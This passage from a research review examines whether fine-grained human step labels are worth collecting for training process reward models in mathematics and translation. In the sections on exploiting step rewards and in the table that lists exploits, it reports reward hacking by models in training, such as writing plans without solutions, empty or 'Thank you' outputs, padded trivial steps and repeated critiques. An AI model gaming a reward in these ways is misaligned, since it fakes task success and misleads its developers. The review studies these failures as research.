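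Rad and colleagues treat reward flips as independent across samples, so a correct solution that misses its reward once will usually get it the next time. In Zhu and Kang's data, a problem with a wrong answer key always penalises the right answer and rewards one particular wrong answer, so more samples only reinforce the mistake. A trained PRM usually resembles Zhu and Kang's case, because it gives the same text the same score every time.

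Real human errors also made trained models less accurate. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with human-written database queries, and corrected 372 of them. They trained five language models on the original and corrected versions. Accuracy was 5.7% to 12.1% lower with the original version. An algorithm designed to correct for noisy rewards did not consistently help. The rewards judged only final results, so the experiment did not measure how much harm the same share of wrong step labels would do.

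### How models exploit step rewards

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K. It worked well for selection. When it chose one of 1,024 answers to each competition problem in the MATH dataset, 62.6% of its choices were right, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote.

The same PRM also caused problems in reinforcement learning, where algorithms usually credit each solution step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones. The PRM gave high scores to opening steps that planned a solution and lower scores to steps that carried it out and contained mistakes. Summing these scores taught the language model to plan without solving anything. Training collapsed at training step 25, and by training step 80 the model's average test score was about 30, down from 39.5 before training.

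Cheng and colleagues then credited each step up to the worst one with the worst score, and gave later steps no credit. This method averaged 49.3, compared with 48.3 for rewards based on an answer key, and matched the answer-key method's accuracy on one test in about 30% as many training steps. But at step 270, the PRM's rewards rose while the share of right answers fell sharply. The 49.3 comes from the best saved version of the model, and a developer without an answer key would have trouble knowing when to stop training.

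Adding answer keys for a tenth of the problems prevented this failure and raised the average to 53.3. Nearly all of the gain over the answer key alone came from one 40-problem test. But the combination also beat the answer key by about 3 to 4 points on two other language models, which makes the improvement more convincing.

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) reports several further exploits with a PRM trained on a language model's labels, which agreed with the researchers' own on 89% of steps. One of their rewards gave 40% of its weight to the share of steps the PRM scored as correct. A failed solution with one bad step out of three earns 0.27 from this part, but splitting its two good steps into 29 raises that to 0.39. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model rewarded for writing critiques that resembled human ones. Late in training,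 the model repeated the same critique over and over.

| What the model learned to write | What made it pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Plans without solutions | Summed step scores | Cheng and colleagues |
| One enormous step | A baseline that penalised solutions with many steps | Cheng and colleagues |
| "Thank you" or nothing at all | High PRM scores for empty or irrelevant steps | Cheng and colleagues |
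| Many trivial steps | A reward for the share of steps that are right | Rahman and colleagues |
| A whole solution in one step | Step rewards divided by the number of steps | Rahman and colleagues |
| A different, already solved problem after the answer | A verdict without checks on the format | Rahman and colleagues |
| The same critique repeated | A reward for similarity to human critiques | *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* |

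All of these exploits can occur even when annotators make no mistakes. "Thank you" contains no error, and ten trivial steps can all be correct. Perfect agreement between annotators would not have prevented the exploits. Selection is less vulnerable to them because the original model rarely writes such outputs, while reinforcement learning makes them more common once they earn a reward. Errors that annotators all miss add to the risk, but these experiments do not measure how much.

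### When a noisy dense reward is better

A dense reward with many errors can still assign blame more accurately than a sparse one. Suppose a 40-sentence solution first goes wrong at sentence 25. A sparse reward penalizes all 40 sentences, including 24 good ones. A dense reward starts the penalty where a judge places the error. If the judge places it three sentences too early, three good sentences are penalized. If the judge places it three sentences too late, three bad sentences go unpenalized.

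*Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with language models as judges. In a sample with human labels, one judge was off by an average of 3.3 sentences when locating the first mistake, even with a correct solution to consult. During training, wrong solutions received the usual penalty from the marked mistake onwards and roughly none before it. This training method did better than the sparse reward in every setting tested, by an average of 7%. It also did better than a version in which the same judge gave one verdict per solution, so marking the mistake's location seems to have helped.

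Their method limits the harm from bad judgments. The judge locates mistakes only in solutions that an answer checker has already rejected, and training falls back on the sparse reward if the judge cannot solve the problem itself. The researchers also did not give positive rewards to the text before a mistake, because the model could earn more reward by making that text longer.

In a rough calculation, a PRM's imperfect step verdicts carry more information about each step than a perfect verdict on the whole solution once the solution has six or more steps. Suppose each of $T$ steps is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, and the answer is right only if every step is. Getting one step right then raises the chance of a sparse reward by $0.9^{T-1}$, the chance that all the other steps are right, which is about 0.59 for six steps. If the PRM misses 30% of wrong steps and falsely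 flags 10% of right ones, getting the step right raises the chance of a good step score by 1 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.6, regardless of the solution's length.

| Number of steps | Effect on a perfect sparse reward | Effect on a noisy step reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.60 |

The sparse reward is more informative than the noisy step reward for solutions of up to about six steps, and less informative for longer ones. This holds only if the PRM's errors are random. If the PRM tends to score a certain kind of wrong step higher than a right one, the step reward has a negative effect for that kind of step at any solution length.

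Rahman and colleagues compared whole-solution and step-level rewards from the same PRM. When they rewarded each solution according to the PRM's overall verdict, average accuracy on three tests was 41.1%. Accuracy rose to 44.0% when they rewarded only steps judged right in accepted solutions and penalized only steps judged wrong in rejected ones. This worked only with an added penalty that discouraged the model being trained from splitting its steps. Another way of mixing in step scores reached 41.2%, so denser rewards did not help by themselves.

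Very small units can also make a dense reward too noisy to be useful. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, found that ordinary reward models, trained to score complete answers, were often close to chance when comparing two answers using only the first half of each. Nikulkov suggests combining token scores into sentence or step scores to reduce the noise.

A noisy dense reward is therefore most likely to beat a cleaner sparse one when outputs are long and mostly right, and when errors in locating a mistake are small compared with the length of the output. The reward model's errors must also have no pattern that the language model can learn to exploit, or an independent check must limit how much reward the language model can gain by exploiting it. An answer key can provide that check in mathematics. For a long answer about the Danube, developers would have to keep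 collecting human judgments on the model's new outputs.

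## Whether training on human labels pays off despite the disagreement

Fine-grained human labels are worth collecting despite their errors if training on them gives better results than training on the alternatives. Researchers first compared them with coarser feedback, such as answer keys and preferences between whole answers, and later with step labels from language models.

### Early comparisons with coarser feedback

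In 2022, Uesato and colleagues found that rewarding steps and rewarding final answers gave similar accuracy on grade-school arithmetic. Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2023 with a stronger model, far more labels and harder problems. Their PRM, trained on PRM800K, picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 competition problems, choosing from 1,860 candidates for each. An ORM did only slightly better than a majority vote, and the PRM's lead over both grew with the number of candidates. On 234 questions from newer exams, the PRM got 72.9% right, the ORM 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

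These scores depend only on final answers, so the annotators' habits could not have inflated them. But the two reward models were trained on different solutions. The ORM had about ten times as many, sampled at random, while most of the PRM's were wrong solutions that an earlier PRM had rated highly. The ORM's solutions were also graded against an answer key, so those with faulty reasoning counted as correct if they reached the right answer.

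Removing these differences with human labels would have been too expensive, so Lightman and colleagues used their large PRM to label the solutions that smaller reward models trained on. When trained on the same solutions, the smaller models did better with step labels than with whole-solution labels, whether those came from the large PRM or from an answer key. This held for every training set size they tested.

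The controlled test shows that locating errors helps when the labels are consistent. It does not show how much disagreement between annotators matters, because its labels came from the large PRM, which always gives the same text the same label. The evidence that human labels were good enough comes from the first comparison, which was not controlled.

Wu and colleagues compared fine-grained labels with preferences on long answers to factual questions. They trained one language model with their three error-specific reward models and another with a reward model based on preferences. The same workers gave both kinds of feedback, and each kind took about six minutes per question. Workers then marked errors in the two models' answers to 200 test questions.

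The model trained with fine-grained rewards made fewer factual errors and wrote less irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text. Preference training also reduced factual errors, but the model produced more irrelevance and repetition than it did before that training. On completeness, workers preferred the fine-grained model's answer in 19.5% of cases and the preference-trained model's in 9.5%, and rated the rest as ties.

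The overall result was closer. Workers rated the fine-grained model's answer better in 61 cases and worse in 49. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about three times in ten.

The comparison also changed both what workers judged and how often rewards arrived. Wu and colleagues isolated the effect of reward frequency in a separate experiment on toxic text, using the same automatic toxicity scorer either once per output or after each sentence. The toxicity score was 0.130 with one reward per output and 0.081 with a reward after each sentence, so denser rewards helped.

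The fine-grained reward models matched the human label on 69.6% of sub-sentences for relevance and 77.8% of sentences for facts. Some mismatches must be errors in the test labels. If the workers' error rates are 9% and 4%, as estimated earlier from their agreement, and the models and workers err independently, the models' true accuracies are about 74% and 80%, so errors in the test labels explain only a few percentage points of the mismatch. Errors in the training labels may explain more, especially for relevance. Wu and colleagues examined 20 of the relevance model's mismatches, and all of them involved background information whose relevance is debatable.

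The preference reward model was even weaker, correctly predicting which of two answers workers preferred 57.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### How automatic step labels work and fail

One automatic method judges a step by what can follow it. As *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes, a language model continues the solution from that step to a final answer several times. The label can be the share of continuations that reach the right answer,

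$$\hat{c}_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}(a_k = a^*)$$

where $K$ is the number of continuations, $a_k$ is the answer that continuation $k$ reaches and $a^*$ is the correct answer. More often, developers call the step right if any continuation succeeds. A method called OmegaPRM saves computation by searching for the first error. It tests a step in the middle, then looks in the later half if a continuation succeeds and in the earlier half if none does. In a 16-step solution, this takes about four tests instead of sixteen.

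This method can mislabel both incorrect and correct steps. In the pencil problem, step 2 wrongly says that 84 − 20 = 54, but a capable model continuing from there may correct the mistake, which makes the step look right. Step 1 correctly gives 84 pencils, but it looks wrong if every continuation gets the subtraction wrong.

Suppose a continuation reaches the correct answer with probability $r$ from a wrong step and $s$ from a right step. If the method passes a step when at least one of $K$ continuations succeeds, it passes a wrong step with probability $1-(1-r)^K$ and rejects a right one with probability $(1-s)^K$. With eight continuations and $r = 0.1$, it passes 57% of wrong steps. If the problem is so hard that $s$ is also 0.1, it rejects 43% of right steps. Using 32 continuations lowers false rejections to 3% but raises false passes to 97%.

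*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* compared the human labels in PRM800K with labels derived from model-written continuations. Across the seven models tested, the labels matched on only 61.0% to 66.5% of steps. Using a larger model did not guarantee closer agreement. A general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters reached 63.1%, while a math model with 1.5 billion reached 65.5%.

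In the image-based dataset that Li and colleagues studied, a step counts as right if at least one of 16 continuations succeeds. Under this rule, only 3.57% of 3.17 million steps count as wrong. They regard a "right" label based on only a few successes as effectively flipped.

The other method uses a language model to read the solution and judge each step. Unlike continuation labels, it can work without a known final answer. Ding and colleagues describe this as distilling a large model's ability to find errors into a smaller PRM. The PRM can therefore learn to miss the same errors as the judge.

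### Human and automatic labels compared

In December 2024, Zheng and colleagues used ProcessBench to compare a 7-billion-parameter PRM they had trained on PRM800K's human labels with five other open PRMs. They scored each model by F1, the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty and on sound solutions. Their PRM averaged 56.5, and the others averaged 26.6 to 42.1. The three that relied on continuation labels scored lowest. One of the other PRMs did slightly better than theirs on grade-school problems (70.8 to 68.2) but much worse on the hardest subset (21.0 to 44.3).

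These PRMs also started from different language models. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) removed that difference in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* by training the same model on each kind of label. They also used each PRM to choose the best of eight solutions to each problem in seven other tests.

| Source of the labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | F1 on the hardest subset | Correct answers, best of eight |
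|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, older public dataset | 440,000 | 28.9 | 7.7 | 64.3% |
| Continuations, new dataset | 860,000 | 40.1 | 19.8 | 65.9% |
| Model judge, new dataset | 860,000 | 46.5 | 36.1 | 65.3% |
| Humans (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 44.3 | 64.9% |

Training on human labels gave the best error detection from the smallest dataset, and the advantage held on problems harder than any in PRM800K. Part of the advantage may come from the choice of solutions rather than the labels. PRM800K consists mostly of convincing wrong solutions, and Lightman and colleagues estimated that choosing solutions this way makes labelling about 2.6 times as efficient.

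When the PRMs picked solutions, the order of the last three rows was reversed, but the differences were small, and a majority vote scored 66.2%, higher than all four PRMs. Zhang and colleagues point out that this test rewards solutions with right answers even when the reasoning is wrong. A PRM can lose a point for rejecting such a solution. On the hardest ProcessBench subset, the PRM trained on human labels found the error in 28.2% of faulty solutions with right answers, compared with 1.2% for the PRM trained on the older continuation labels.

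Zhang and colleagues multiplied the step scores, which also favoured human labels. Multiplication suits a PRM that judges whether each step is correct. A PRM trained on continuations predicts whether the solution will succeed, and its score for the last step already reflects the earlier steps. Zhang and colleagues found that using only the last step's score worked significantly better for such PRMs, while multiplication worked better for those trained on human or judge labels.

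### Matching human labels without annotators

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic methods, keeping a solution only if both placed the first error at the same step. The methods tend to make different mistakes, since the judge may mark a step wrong even when continuations from it can recover. This kept about 40% of the 860,000 samples, and a PRM trained on the remaining samples was about as good at detecting errors as one trained on all the judge's labels.

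With a larger set of automatic labels, filtered from 3 million samples to 1.5 million, the same 7-billion-parameter model reached an F1 of 73.5, 17 points higher than with PRM800K's human labels. It also picked right answers 67.6% of the time, this time beating the majority vote. However, the automatic set provided far more training data than PRM800K, and collecting human labels on that scale would be extremely expensive.

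Prompted language models had already done better as judges. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 on ProcessBench without special training for the task, and the open model QwQ-32B-Preview scored 71.5. These 2024 models write out their reasoning before each verdict, which makes them slower than a PRM that only outputs scores. Xiong and colleagues train a judge of this kind on labels derived from checked final answers, so it needs no human step labels either. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey from August 2026, describes another option, PRIME, which infers step rewards from final results and updates the reward model while the language model trains.

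Gadetsky and colleagues went further in May 2026 and used neither human labels nor an answer key. Their method proposes a first error at step $j$, inserts a plus sign after each earlier step and a minus sign after step $j$, and measures how probable a language model finds those signs:

$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j}\log p_t^+$$

Here $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ are the probabilities of a plus and a minus sign after step $t$. The method scores about 13 solutions in one sequence, so the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones. A PRM then learns to choose positions with high combined scores. The language model sometimes gave high scores just because every solution had the same label, so the researchers added a penalty for that.

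This PRM averaged about 48 on ProcessBench, compared with 37 when the same language model judged each solution separately. Both are below the 56.5 that Zheng and colleagues reached with human labels and a smaller model specialised in mathematics.

Gadetsky and colleagues also trained a PRM on PRM800K's human labels, starting from the same language model as their unsupervised PRM. When choosing the best of eight solutions, the unsupervised PRM was right 60.1% of the time and the human-trained one 60.0%. Eight other PRMs scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, including the two that differed by 17 points on ProcessBench, which scored 60.6% and 60.4%. This kind of selection test is therefore too insensitive to show which labels are better.

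Reinforcement learning revealed larger differences. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics tests after training a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Source of the reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer key | 43.2% |
| PRM trained on human labels | 45.8% |
| PRM trained on human labels, plus answer key for 10% of problems | 46.5% |
| Unsupervised PRM | 47.3% |

Training with the human-trained PRM gave better results than training with the answer key, but only because the researchers used the last model saved before training collapsed. The language model had learned to write almost nothing, and this PRM gave such output a reward of about 0.65. With a 7-billion-parameter math model, training collapsed within 50 iterations, too early to produce a usable result. Training with the unsupervised PRM did not collapse for either model.

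A third, general-purpose model exploited both PRMs. It wrote empty answers with the PRM trained on human labels, and stopped after a single correct step with the unsupervised PRM.

To find the cause, Gadetsky and colleagues trained another PRM with the ordinary supervised method, but on labels from the unsupervised PRM. The language model no longer learned to write empty answers, although it still exploited the reward by putting the whole solution in one step. The weakness therefore came mainly from the pattern of the human labels. The experiment does not show whether annotators' mistakes caused it or perfectly consistent human labels would have the same effect.

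### Rewards from translation errors

*Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (Ramos, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) tested rewards on individual words in translation. It used xCOMET, a model that predicts which spans human annotators would mark as errors and how severe they would rate them. Each word in a predicted span received a reward that depended on the severity. The table shows the quality of English–French translations as measured by COMET22, an automatic metric.

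| Reward scheme | Correct word | Minor error | Major error | Critical error | COMET22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | | | | | 86.0 |
| Right or wrong only | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.9 |
| Standard MQM weights | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 86.0 |
| Gradual penalties | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.9 |
| Gradual rewards | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.2 |

Only one scoring scheme improved the translations, and it gives a small reward even to words in critical errors. Whether the same predicted errors help training can therefore depend on the reward values a developer assigns to them.

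Human ratings showed less improvement than the automatic measures. On 200 short English–German texts, one translator gave average scores of 66.9 to translations from the model trained with word rewards and 66.8 to those from the model trained with sentence rewards. Another translator gave 56.1 and 57.6. On a second set that included much longer texts, the model trained with word rewards scored 2.3 points higher on a 100-point scale, with the clearest gains on the longest texts. This fits the earlier calculation that dense rewards help more as outputs get longer.

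Lyu, Song and Qu (2026), in *Is Human Annotation Necessary?*, tested whether a model needs error spans marked by humans to learn to find translation errors. They had a language model annotate each translation 256 times and kept the annotation that overlapped most with the others. They then trained the model on the annotations they kept and repeated the process. For comparison, they trained the same model on human spans for the same translations. The table shows results against human labels from a later year, where higher is better.

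| Training labels | Comparing translation systems | Comparing translations of a sentence | Span overlap, with partial credit | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.851 | 0.518 | 0.874 | 0.396 |
| Human spans | 0.826 | 0.571 | 0.915 | 0.454 |
| Model's own spans, two rounds | 0.864 | 0.573 | 0.933 | 0.535 |

Training on human spans improved the model on three of the four measures, but training on its own spans improved it more. Inconsistent human annotation is a plausible reason. The human spans came from four years of competitions, and groups of translators can differ greatly in how many errors they mark. Choosing the most typical of 256 of the model's annotations gives it a more consistent target.

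### When the test shares the labels' conventions

The annotators of PRM800K and ProcessBench had almost the same task, which was to find the first wrong step in a solution. ProcessBench therefore favours PRMs trained on human labels like those in PRM800K. A PRM trained on continuations could correctly predict that a model will recover from "84 − 20 = 54" and still fail ProcessBench for not flagging the step. Best-of-N selection instead favours PRMs trained on continuations, which helps explain why the two tests ranked the labels in opposite orders.

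Shared conventions do not guarantee better results, however. The PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on filtered automatic labels beat the human-trained one on ProcessBench, which should have favored the human-trained one. But the automatically trained PRM also had an advantage, because some of the test solutions came from models that wrote solutions for its training data. The Qwen team at Alibaba built both the test and this PRM, and about 69% of the test solutions come from Qwen models, including roughly 23% from two mathematical models that contributed to the PRM's training data. The solutions in PRM800K came from an OpenAI model. A fairer test would use solutions from models that contributed to neither training set.

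Wu and colleagues used the same workers and instructions to label their training data and to evaluate the trained models. If those workers were unusually strict about background information, the language model would learn to leave it out and the workers would report fewer errors, though other readers might find the answers too bare. The comparison of overall quality is less exposed to this problem, because workers made the kind of judgment that the preference-trained model had learned from. The advantage of fine-grained labels was also smallest in that comparison.

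Automatic evaluation can be circular too, when the same measure is also used in training. Ramos and colleagues used xCOMET both to reward translations and as one of their measures of quality. Lyu and colleagues chose their training annotations with the same overlap score that they later reported. Span F1 also rose, which suggests a real improvement. But with more rounds of one version of the training, the overlap score rose from 0.920 to 0.939 while accuracy in comparing translations of the same sentence fell from 0.578 to 0.530.

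Errors in the test labels also limit how accurately a score measures a model's ability. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some of their error positions may be wrong, especially for Olympiad-level problems. In the hardest subset, two of five experts had disputed more than a quarter of the labels on faulty solutions. If a third of the disputed labels are wrong and all the others are right, a perfect model would match only 91% of the labels on these solutions.

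Wrong labels matter little when comparing weaker models. If two models truly find 50% and 60% of the first errors and never match a wrong label, they would score about 46% and 55%, so the better one would still be clearly ahead. Wrong labels matter more when scores are near the maximum, where a model can lose points for finding an error that the experts missed. Comparing the strongest models therefore requires experts to recheck the solutions on which the models and the labels disagree.
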